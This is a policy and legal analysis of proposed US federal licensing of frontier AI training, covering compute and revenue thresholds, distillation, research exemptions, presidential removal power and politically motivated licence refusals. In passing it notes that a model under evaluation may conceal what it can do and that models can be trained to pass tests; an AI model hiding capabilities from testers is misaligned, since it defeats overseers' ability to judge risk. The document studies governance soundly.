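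The two methods should roughly agree, but the counting rules can still matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below 10^25, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25. Engineers use the smaller figure because it reflects the operations the chips perform. A law should specify that method, and whether to include abandoned runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Neither the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) nor the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 prescribes a method.

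### What the thresholds mean for a university

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14, so a training run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours.

| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| H100 chips needed to finish in 90 days | About 3,200 | About 32,000 |
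| Rental cost at $2 per chip-hour | About $14 million | About $140 million |
| Time on a 500-chip campus cluster | About 19 months | About 16 years |

The $2 price is reasonable but somewhat low. DeepSeek assumed the same rate when it estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. Many customers paid between $2 and $3 an hour for an H100 in 2025, and at $3 the smaller run in the table would cost about $21 million. None of these figures includes salaries, data or the experiments that come before the final run.

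A cluster of 500 chips is large for a university. Princeton announced a 300-chip H100 cluster in 2024, and the University of Texas at Austin announced one with 600. No university is likely to give its whole cluster to one project for 19 months, so a threshold of 10^25 operations would rarely affect training on campus, and a threshold of 10^26 would almost never affect it.

Public supercomputers can bring universities close to the threshold of 10^25 operations. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, an open model they had trained with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, training it took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly two-thirds of the threshold. An American university with similar access to a national laboratory's computers could cross the threshold with its next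 model.

Better chips will also put more developers above a fixed compute threshold. Nvidia's later B200 is a little more than twice as fast as the H100 on the same kind of arithmetic, so 500 of them would reach 10^25 operations in under nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that performance per dollar rises by about 30 per cent a year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $4 million and one of 10^26 about $37 million.

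*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have trained 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A scheme that Congress designed for a handful of companies could therefore have to handle dozens of applicants within a few years, many of them far behind the frontier by then.

### Whether compute measures danger

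In their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute was the best available way to pick out general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, developers can calculate the amount before they start training, and outsiders can check it. A high threshold also exempts most small companies. But Heim and Koessler wanted compute to be only a first filter. They thought regulators should update the threshold, add other measures, and examine each model to decide what safeguards it needs.

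Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, was much more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often overtake larger ones within a year or so. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the far larger Falcon 180B in 2024, a year after Falcon's release. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute, by the formula above. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves with the compute of other recent models, together with an index combining several measures of risk.

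Neither paper supports relying on a fixed compute figure alone, so they are closer than their conclusions suggest. The harm done by a crude compute threshold depends on what a developer must do after crossing it. The harm is limited if the developer only has to report the training run or let officials test the model. A licence would make every harmless project above the threshold wait for approval. Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a filter therefore supports licensing less strongly than it supports reporting or testing.

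Reasoning models have strengthened Hooker's side of the argument. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them to do so through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3, and reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this further training cost $294,000, about a twentieth of what it had reported for V3's final run. During the training, an early version's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent, an improvement that a threshold based on compute would barely have reflected.

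A developer can also improve a model's results without further training by using more compute each time it answers, known as inference compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in inference compute would undermine rules based on training compute. A model that is harmless on a laptop could be dangerous when run in a data centre, and the authority would have decided on the licence before anyone knew how much compute users would have. Ord found the effect less clear if developers used the extra compute inside the laboratory to train better models.

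California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning and other later modifications towards its 10^26 threshold. Some developers now use a lot of compute at this stage. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its initial training. But a model like R1 would still fall below the threshold, because its total remained below 10^25, and the threshold does not count the compute used to answer users.

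### Revenue and capability tests

A revenue threshold is easier to apply than a compute threshold, because companies already keep accounts, and it protects small businesses more directly. The state laws use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, and California sets the line at $500 million a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published before their FRONTIER Act, used revenue to decide whether its frontier rules applied at all. Developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less were exempt from those rules, even if they trained a model above 10^26 operations.

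Income is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by mid-2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would miss such a company, even though it could afford many training runs of 10^26 operations. Harvard reported operating revenue of about $6.5 billion for its 2024 financial year. If a statute counts all of an organisation's income, tuition fees and research grants could put a university over a threshold that Congress meant for technology companies. Drafters could spare universities by counting only income from AI or by exempting them expressly.

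Spending on AI may be a better guide than income. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a similar approach, applying rules to companies with very large AI research budgets, whatever the size of any particular model. This would cover a rich start-up with no customers and remove the temptation to keep each run just under a compute threshold, but it would still miss a cheap model with dangerous abilities.

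A capability test targets the danger directly, so in principle it would catch that cheap model and exempt a large, harmless one. But it is a poor way to decide who needs permission to train, because there is no model to test yet. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so a developer would have to predict how other people might modify its system.

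Testing a finished model is more practical but still unreliable. Testers can miss an ability because they did not find the right way to draw it out, and a model may conceal what it can do. Of the three kinds of threshold, a capability test also gives the most discretion to whoever designs it. An official can make the test slightly harder or easier, and people without technical training may not notice how the change affects a particular company.

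The 2024 bill covered only models that met a compute threshold and were either general-purpose or built for a sensitive field such as chemistry or cyber operations. It would have exempted a very large weather model, and that exemption is useful for science. The model also had to be accessible to users in the United States. That condition fits a rule about release, but under a licence to train, a company could argue that the law did not cover a model it had not yet offered to anyone.

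| Developer | Compute threshold | Revenue above $500 million | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University training on its own cluster | Almost never covered | Covered if the law counts all income | Covered if the model has the listed abilities |
| Open-weight developer with a very large model | Covered | Only if it earns enough | Covered if the model has the listed abilities |
| Small firm fine-tuning someone else's large model | Depends on whether the original run counts | Not covered | Covered if the modified model has the listed abilities |
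| Firm distilling a small model from a large one | Usually not covered | Only if it earns enough | Covered if the small model has the listed abilities |
| Well-funded start-up with no product | Covered if it trains a large model | Not covered | Covered if the model has the listed abilities |
| Large company with a small, specialised model | Not covered | Covered | Usually not covered |

### Fine-tuning, distillation and open weights

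The compute threshold can cover universities and small firms that never train a large model themselves, because modifying somebody else's also counts. The 2024 bill defines a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model, and it sets no minimum amount of work. A doctoral student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, and would have to follow federal standards for testing and cybersecurity and report on them.

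S. 2938 is only a little narrower. It covers a person who "substantially modifies" an advanced system but does not define the phrase. It also covers anyone who "owns" such a system, and a prosecutor might apply that to a laboratory that keeps a copy of an open model. A university could reply that the bill covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and that private research is not commerce. That defence would probably fail once the researchers put their modified model online, because the bill counts open-source release as deployment, and they would then face the bill's minimum daily fine.

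California's SB 53 avoids most of this by covering only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Either rule would exempt nearly all academic fine-tuning, but it would also exempt a small team that strips the safeguards from a powerful open model, because doing so takes very little compute.

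Distillation is even harder to cover. A developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers, which passes on some of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One resulting model, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on the same mathematics competition. By the formula, training its base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the distilled model would need no licence under any of the federal thresholds.

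New York's legislature tried to close this gap in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That threshold would exempt students and hobbyists, but DeepSeek's example suggests that it would also exempt many capable distilled models.

Developers who release their weights openly have the most to lose from broad rules on modification, because their models are useful largely because other people can adapt them. If every adaptation might require a licence, universities and start-ups will tend to use closed models through their owners' servers instead. The law would then favour companies that sell such access, even though it never mentions open models. There is a real safety argument for restricting open models, since nobody can recall published weights. Lawmakers who accept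 that argument should restrict the release of particular dangerous models, without restricting researchers who adapt models already in circulation.

### Exemptions for research

Neither S. 2938 nor the 2024 bill exempts universities. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engaged in academic research. The European Union's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

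A company could exploit a broad exemption for universities by paying one to train a model and then taking the model over. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act addressed this by treating anyone who received full rights to a university's frontier model as its developer. Under a narrow exemption, an official who wanted to trouble a university's AI laboratory could decide that its work was no longer purely academic because it accepted corporate money or computing time, as many do.

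The safest exemption is one that lets a university determine for itself whether it qualifies, using facts such as its accreditation and who holds the rights to the model. A waiver that officials grant case by case works like another licence, and a university whose professors criticise the government would have to ask that government for it.

### Who may move the line

S. 2938 lets the energy secretary propose a new definition of the AI systems it covers by rule, but the rule takes effect only if Congress approves it through a joint resolution that becomes law, which ordinarily requires the president's signature. The new definition could change the compute threshold or replace it with another test. The 2024 bill gave the executive even less power. At least every two years, the commerce secretary would send Congress any recommended changes, based on models' ability to pose the weapons and cyber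 risks that the bill covers. Congress would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

The yearly adjustment that The Standard reports in H.R. 10538, Sanders and Casar's House bill, would not need Congress's approval.

The Great American AI Act draft fell between these. From 2028, the director of CAISI, the AI testing body in the Commerce Department, would recommend each year whether to update the main definitions. The commerce secretary could also make rules defining a "substantial" modification to a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the draft, such a modification requires only a new public report. In a licensing law, the same power could matter as much as control of the threshold, because the secretary could decide which fine-tuned models need permission without changing the threshold.

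A threshold that applies to everyone could still be set to single out one developer. Suppose a licence is required above 10^26 operations and four companies already have one. A fifth developer, whose founder has criticised the president, has trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and no other unlicensed developer has trained one with more than 4 × 10^25. If the secretary lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25, only the fifth developer would newly need a licence. The secretary could defend the change by saying, truthfully, that algorithms have improved. Choosing the threshold would be easy, because Epoch AI publishes estimates of the compute used to train many well-known models.

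A lower threshold could target a university in the same way. If an American university laboratory trained a model the size of Apertus, lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 would require it to get a licence. The leading firms would be unaffected because their models are far above both figures.

An exemption can achieve the same result. A secretary might exempt models that a company offers only through its own servers, on the reasonable ground that the company can watch for misuse. If all but one of the developers above the threshold work that way, only the one that releases its model weights will need a licence. An exemption for companies that signed a defence contract before a certain date would be cruder, but it could still look like a sensible way to avoid duplicate security checks.

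Requiring a vote in Congress makes it harder to aim a threshold at a particular developer, though Congress has singled people out too. In December 1987 it barred the Federal Communications Commission from extending existing waivers of a rule against owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city. The wording was general, but only Rupert Murdoch's company held such waivers. A federal appeals court struck the provision down the following year, in *News America Publishing v. FCC*. A court might find it harder to recognise such targeting in a compute threshold, because an official can nearly always offer a technical reason for it.

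Fixing the compute threshold in law would prevent this kind of targeting but would considerably reduce safety. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model that takes 10^26 operations when a law passes would then take about 10^25, and its developer would need no licence. Over the seven years that S. 2938's testing programme would last, the compute needed would fall more than a thousandfold. The trend may well slow, but even half that pace would leave the threshold badly out of date.

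A fixed compute threshold becomes too strict as cheaper chips push ordinary projects over it, and too lenient as better algorithms let dangerous projects stay under it. Congress could correct both errors, but its record on AI so far suggests that the threshold would stay at 10^26 for years under S. 2938's rule.

A secretary should have more freedom to adjust a threshold that only obliges developers to report a run or submit to testing than one that makes them stop work until the government agrees. An unfair adjustment to the first is a nuisance worth risking so that the secretary can act quickly, but an unfair adjustment to the second could close a laboratory. A law could therefore use two thresholds. The secretary could lower the reporting threshold, which would give officials early warning of cheaper and more capable models, while only Congress could lower the licensing threshold.

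## Who decides: the licensing agency and the president's control over it

Most of the bills in Congress would put a cabinet secretary, or an official under one, in charge of granting and refusing licences, while Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework called for an independent oversight body. Those options used to differ a great deal, because Congress could stop a president from dismissing the heads of an independent agency over policy disagreements. The Supreme Court largely ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), so a president can now probably dismiss the head of any agency with the power to refuse a licence.

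### How a president controls an agency

Presidents nominate the heads of departments and commissions, and the Senate confirms or rejects them. A Democratic Senate will vote on President Trump's nominees from January 2027, which will somewhat limit whom he can appoint. But a president can usually appoint an acting department head for 210 days or longer without the Senate's agreement. The law on temporary appointments does not cover seats on independent commissions, so a president who dismisses a commissioner generally has to leave the seat empty until the Senate confirms a successor.

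Once an official has a particular decision to make, the president's power to dismiss them matters more than the power to appoint them. In 1833 Andrew Jackson wanted to take the government's deposits out of the Second Bank of the United States. The law gave that decision to the Treasury secretary, William Duane, who refused. Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who carried out the order. Lawyers still disagree over whether a president may make a decision that a statute assigns to someone else, but a president who can dismiss that official rarely needs to make it himself.

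President Trump increased White House control over independent agencies in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). It allows the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, to adjust an independent agency's spending by activity or project, and to forbid spending on particular activities or projects as far as the law allows. In a licensing scheme, this could amount to refusing a licence. If the budget office released no money for reviewing open-weight models, for example, their developers would wait indefinitely for a licence.

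The order also requires independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. Decisions on individual applications would escape this review because they are not rules. But the rules set what an applicant has to prove, and the White House could ask for a change that would hurt one company in particular. The order also makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on every employee of the executive branch. If a statute let an agency refuse a licence for a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", the attorney general could issue an opinion on what those words meant, and the official handling the application would have to follow it.

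The same order requires the chairmen of independent agencies to coordinate their policies regularly with the White House, and requires each agency to employ a White House liaison. A later president could revoke these requirements by signing a new order. The power to dismiss is more durable, because the Supreme Court has now based it on the Constitution.

### The possible deciders compared

| Decider | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | How the president could order a refusal |
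|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet department | President, with the Senate | President, for any reason | By telling the secretary |
| Office inside Commerce or Energy | Usually the president, with the Senate | President, for any reason | By telling the secretary or the head of the office |
| Multi-member commission | President, with the Senate | President, for any reason, since *Slaughter* | By persuading or replacing a majority |
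| CAISI | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary; perhaps the president directly | Through the commerce secretary |
| Federal court | President, with the Senate, for life | Congress, by impeachment | No lawful way |

A cabinet department can act quickly because the secretary alone decides, but the secretary usually has other duties. The commerce secretary promotes American industry, and the energy secretary runs national laboratories that work with AI companies, so either might see a licence as something to trade. Giving the decision to an office inside the department puts it closer to people who understand the technology but does little to keep politics out, because the secretary can overrule the office or, with the president's help, replace its head.

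A five-member commission still has two advantages over an agency with a single head, even though the president can dismiss its members. He needs three people to do as he asks instead of one, and any of them may resign or object in public. Federal law also requires commissions to hold most meetings in the open, although they can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or national security, and those exceptions would cover much of an AI licensing case. These advantages make a commission slower, and they protect an applicant only if some commissioners are willing to lose their jobs.

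CAISI has more relevant expertise than a new commission would have at first, but it's easier for a president to control. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without a statute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and mission in June 2025. A president can also give its work to other agencies. The Blaze's opinion column *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) reports that the June 2026 executive order put the Treasury and the NSA in charge of classified benchmarks for frontier models.

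Congress could write CAISI into law and give it the power to license. But unless the president appointed its director with the Senate's consent, the commerce secretary or an under secretary would have to be able to overturn the director's decisions. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that officials appointed by a department head cannot make final decisions for the executive branch without review by someone the Senate has confirmed.

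A court offers by far the strongest protection against a presidential order to refuse a licence. Federal judges serve for life, and nobody can cut their pay. But judges decide disputes, and the Constitution limits how far Congress can ask them to do an agency's work. In 1930 the Supreme Court declined to review a lower court's decision on a radio licence because the law had made that court, in effect, a second licensing agency. A careful statute would therefore give the judge a dispute to decide, by having the government ask for a training run to be blocked and letting the developer respond.

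Even then, the president would control the government's lawyers. He could tell them to oppose one company's training run and ignore a similar run by an ally. The judge could reject a weak case against the company, but couldn't hear a strong case against the ally if the government chose not to bring it.

### How the law on removal changed

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but the only way to remove them that it mentions is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster in Oregon without the Senate's consent, despite an 1876 law that required it. The Court reasoned that a president has to execute the laws through other people and must be able to remove those he can no longer be responsible for. It accepted that it might be improper for a president to influence some decisions that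 officials make about individuals after a hearing, but said he could later dismiss an official because of such a decision.

*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) created the exception that independent agencies relied on. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. By law, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had claimed none of these. The Court ruled unanimously against him. It held that Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal because the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts, work it called quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this model.

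The Court later narrowed the exception in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), striking down the same kind of protection for the single director of a consumer agency. After that, Congress could no longer expect to protect one powerful official heading a licensing agency, but a commission still looked safe. The Court left *Humphrey's Executor* standing for expert commissions without substantial executive power, though it doubted that the FTC had ever been one.

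Executive Order 14215 then asserted that the president supervises the whole executive branch, including the independent agencies. A month later, in March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which were bound by the 1935 precedent.

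The Supreme Court ruled for Trump six to three on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officials who use that power on his behalf must answer to him. He relied heavily on the First Congress, which created the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could dismiss their heads. He wrote that all that remained of *Humphrey's Executor* was its observation that an agency with "no part of the executive power" could be independent, and the majority overruled anything else in it.

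Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, answered that the Constitution contains no such rule and that more than a dozen presidents had worked with independent agencies. She argued that the 1789 debates settled whether a president could dismiss officials without Congress's permission, but left open whether Congress could limit the reasons for dismissal. The breadth of the majority's test matters more to anyone drafting a licensing law than this historical dispute does. The majority counted three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing them. An AI licensing agency would almost certainly need all three.

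The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, remains an exception. The Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about Trump's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, by five votes to four on the same day, according to Ballotpedia. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the decision as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal, while the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. Neither reading would help an AI agency much, because the *Slaughter* majority tied the Federal Reserve's special position to the national banks of the early republic, and AI licensing has no comparable history.

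The ruling may also apply to officials well below agency heads. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss officials appointed by a department head, such as CAISI's director. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, was struck by the opinion's breadth, and the ABA Journal reports that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. That would include the scientists who test a model and write the assessment a licence depends on.

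### What is left of the independent oversight body

Congress could still set up Blumenthal and Hawley's oversight body as a commission separate from any department, with its own experts and strict rules against working for the companies it regulates. That would give it some independence from industry. But the president could remove its members at will, and in that respect it would resemble an office inside the Commerce Department.

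Congress can probably still protect officials from dismissal by the president if they study AI but have no power over developers. The majority in *Slaughter* distinguished executive power from gathering information to help Congress legislate. The Government Accountability Office, for example, audits federal programmes for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could test models and publish the results, so a secretary who refused a licence for a model it had found safe would have to explain the disagreement. The office could not issue licences, and its protection would be harder to defend legally if it forced companies to hand over their models.

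A specialised tribunal to hear appeals against refusals is a less certain option. The Court expressly left open whether Congress may protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, which hears federal tax disputes but is outside the ordinary judiciary. An AI tribunal might qualify for any such exception if it only heard appeals and made no policy. But the majority also treated an agency's decisions in individual cases as executive power, so a drafter should not make the whole scheme depend on the exception.

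A law that tried to restore full independence could leave applicants worse off than one that did not try. When the Court has found a protection from dismissal unconstitutional, it has usually struck out that clause and left the rest of the law in force. Congress might give a commission very broad discretion because it trusted the commission to be independent, and the president could then take control of all those powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned that such powers are hard to recover. Congress can grant them by a simple majority but may need enough votes to override a veto to take them back.

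A drafter who still wants a protected commission should therefore add a clause ending the licensing power if a court strikes down the protection. Courts don't always follow such clauses, but without one a court would probably remove the protection and leave the licensing power in place. An expiry date would also help, because the president cannot veto a failure to renew.

### The arguments over presidential control

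Presidential control makes the president answerable to voters for the agency's decisions. If the agency licenses a model that helps to cause a disaster, or keeps useful ones off the market for years, voters can blame the president, whereas few of them could name a commissioner. Voters who choose between candidates with different views of AI may also fairly expect the winner's policy to take effect. Roberts made the general argument in *Slaughter* that spreading power among several people also spreads the blame.

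Supporters of presidential control can add that independent commissions were never as expert or neutral as their name suggested. Gorsuch noted that Humphrey seems to have owed his seat more to party loyalty than to expertise, and had close ties to a timber industry that the FTC had investigated. Roberts argued that agencies the president does not control tend to become more obedient to Congress, whose members control their budgets and want to please donors and local companies. A president can also act within hours on secret intelligence about a dangerous model, while a commission might have to arrange a meeting first.

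The argument from speed is strong in an emergency, but it supports a power to stop a dangerous model more than a power to refuse ordinary applications. The argument from accountability is good for general policy, such as whether to pause the largest training runs, but much weaker for a single application. Hardly any voters would notice that a small laboratory had waited nine months for a licence, and those who did would weigh it against the economy, wars and everything else a president does. A second-term president also cannot stand for re-election.

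A president also has a personal stake in AI licences that he lacks in most technical decisions. Voters ask chatbots about candidates, and the rich owners of the companies that make these chatbots support one party or the other. Sotomayor warned that agencies without protection could be used to punish enemies and reward allies. Gorsuch, on the other side of the case, had a similar fear, pointing out that a business out of favour might survive one agency's investigation but face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third, now that the president directs them all. A training licence would make such pressure much more powerful, because a developer can survive many fines but cannot train models without permission.

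The Trump administration's main body for coordinating AI policy shows how directly a president can control such a group. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under four officials, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In the announcement, which appears in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump wrote that the group would report to the president and added "(ME!)". The group cannot issue licences, but its first report, due around the start of February 2027, will recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI, so it may influence the design of any licensing agency.

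### If the president ordered a refusal

Suppose a developer has passed every required test, but the president tells the licensing agency to refuse the developer's application because its founder paid for an opponent's campaign. Lawmakers have proposed several safeguards, but most of them would not prevent this.

An expert advisory board could recommend granting the licence, and the secretary could ignore it. The government can also replace the advisers. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. If Congress made the board's approval compulsory, its members would have executive power, and under *Slaughter* the president could then dismiss them at will. Congress can probably protect the advisers from dismissal or make their advice binding, but it is unlikely to be able to do both.

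A board is still worth having if the law requires it to publish its advice before the secretary decides, and the secretary to answer that advice in writing. The developer could then show a court that the government's own experts had found the model safe. The order to refuse the licence would take effect before the court ruled, but it would be harder to defend.

Fixed terms would not stop the order. FTC commissioners serve seven-year terms, and Trump dismissed Slaughter before hers ended. Without protection from dismissal, a fixed term only limits how long an official can stay.

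Partisan balance is nearly as weak a safeguard. The law allows no more than three of the five FTC commissioners to come from one party, but it does not require anyone to fill the other seats. After the dismissals in 2025, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans, which complied with the limit (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). A full commission would not have saved the applicant either, since three loyal members can outvote the other two. Members from the other party can write a dissent and alert Congress, so a president who wants a quiet refusal has a reason to dismiss them first.

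Conflict-of-interest rules would stop an official who owned shares in a rival company from handling the application. But a president's wish to punish an opponent is not a financial interest, and the main federal criminal law on such conflicts does not apply to the president.

An inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, might discover the order and report it to Congress. By then the developer could have lost months, and an inspector general cannot reverse the decision. The president can also dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

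Congress could instead forbid the order itself. A federal law makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer, and tax officials who receive such a request must report it. A similar law for licences would give an honest official a reason to refuse the order and require them to report it. But federal prosecutors, who work for the president, would have to be willing to enforce it. It is also uncertain whether the law would survive a challenge after *Slaughter*.

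Voting rules could do more to limit the president's control. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may still be able to require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority. On most commissions, the president's party would then need the cooperation of at least one member from the other side. The Supreme Court has never questioned procedural rules that apply generally to agencies, though it has not considered one that Congress designed to get round *Slaughter*.

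In a licensing scheme, the effect of such a rule depends on what happens when the commission fails to act. If granting a licence takes a vote, a president could block every application by dismissing members until too few remained to grant one. This would not work if the developer could go ahead unless the commission refused the licence by a deadline, and refusal took four votes however many of the five seats were filled. Three members loyal to the president could not refuse a licence even if he dismissed the other two, because they would still have only three votes. He would need the Senate to confirm at least one new member from outside his party who was willing to vote with them, and the deadline might pass first.

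This protects the developer but reduces safety, because a dangerous model would also go ahead if two members were wrong or two seats were empty. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes out of six seats for its most important decisions, lost its quorum in spring 2025 and could not make those decisions for the rest of the year. A licensing commission without a quorum would approve every application. Congress could reduce this danger by sending undecided applications to a federal court, with a short extension while the judge considered them. The judge would need technical advice that did not come only from the government, which an independent testing office could provide.

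## Vague standards, delay and the right to appeal

If the president tells an official to refuse a licence, the official still has to give a lawful reason. Some statutes would make that difficult, but others would allow almost any reason. The official may not even need a reason, because a long enough delay can make an application fail without a refusal.

### One file, three applicants

Suppose three developers each apply to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and submit identical technical files. One is a firm close to the government, another is a rival whose owner funds the opposition, and the third is a consortium of universities that has won a year on a public supercomputer.

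The new models do not exist yet, so the files contain test results for each developer's latest existing model. Outside testers spent 30 days trying to steal the weights and failed. Volunteers with no training in biology scored five percentage points higher on a test of laboratory planning with the model's help than with a search engine. When managers ordered a practice shutdown, staff stopped the run in six minutes.

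A broad standard might allow a licence only where the training is "consistent with national security and the public interest". A narrow standard might say that the agency must grant a licence if testers fail to steal the weights in 30 days, the gain in biology is ten points or less, and staff can stop a run within 15 minutes. An official who wanted to help the government's friends might decide the applications like this:

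| Applicant | Under the broad standard | Under the narrow standard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm close to the government | Licence after three weeks, to keep the country ahead of China | Licence |
| Rival whose owner funds the opposition | Refusal after 90 days, because of the gain in biology | Licence |
| University consortium | No decision, only repeated questions about foreign students | Licence |

Under the broad standard, each decision looks reasonable on its own. The United States does compete with China, a five-point gain in biology might help a terrorist a little, and foreign governments do sometimes recruit students as spies. The unequal treatment becomes visible only when someone compares the files. The friendly firm's model produced the same gain in biology, and competition with China was just as good a reason to license the rival. An honest official could have made any one of these decisions,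 so a court that saw only one file would struggle to find anything wrong with it.

The narrow standard gives the official much less discretion. Someone would have to falsify a test result or openly break the law to refuse the rival.

Relying on tests has a serious weakness, though, because nobody can list every danger in advance. A model might pass all three tests and still be very good at something harmful that no test covers, and developers will learn to train models that do well on the tests. Someone also has to choose the pass marks. An agency could set the biology limit at four points, which would stop all three developers, and then grant a waiver to the developer it favours. But it would have to do both publicly, which makes the favour easier to challenge.

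The proposals in Congress lie between these two standards. The 2024 bill on release covered only weapons and cyber risks, but the biology result might still have been grounds to block the rival's model, because the under secretary would have judged whether a developer had done enough to reduce the risk. Sanders and Casar's bill is closer to the broad standard, at least until its new department writes the rules.

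### Signs of a political refusal

An applicant who suspects political gatekeeping usually has to prove it from how the agency behaved. The best evidence is that the agency treated a similar applicant differently. The procedure may differ as well as the result, as it did in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, when the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth wanted a permit to protest against segregation.

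Shuttlesworth sent a representative to City Hall, where Commissioner Eugene "Bull" Connor told her that she would not get a permit and threatened to "picket" her over to the city jail. Shuttlesworth then telegraphed a request himself, and Connor replied that only the full City Commission could grant one. The Supreme Court recounted this in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), and noted that lawyers in a related case had offered to prove that the city clerk issued permits to other groups at the request of the police traffic bureau, and that the commission had never handled an application itself. Few officials are as blunt as Connor, but an applicant can often find out whether it alone has had to follow a special procedure.

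Shifting reasons are another sign. The agency might tell the rival firm that its weights are not secure and then, when the firm points to the failed attempts at theft, object to the biology result instead. Officials can honestly notice a second problem late, but the biology result was in the file from the first day, so the firm could fairly ask why nobody had mentioned it.

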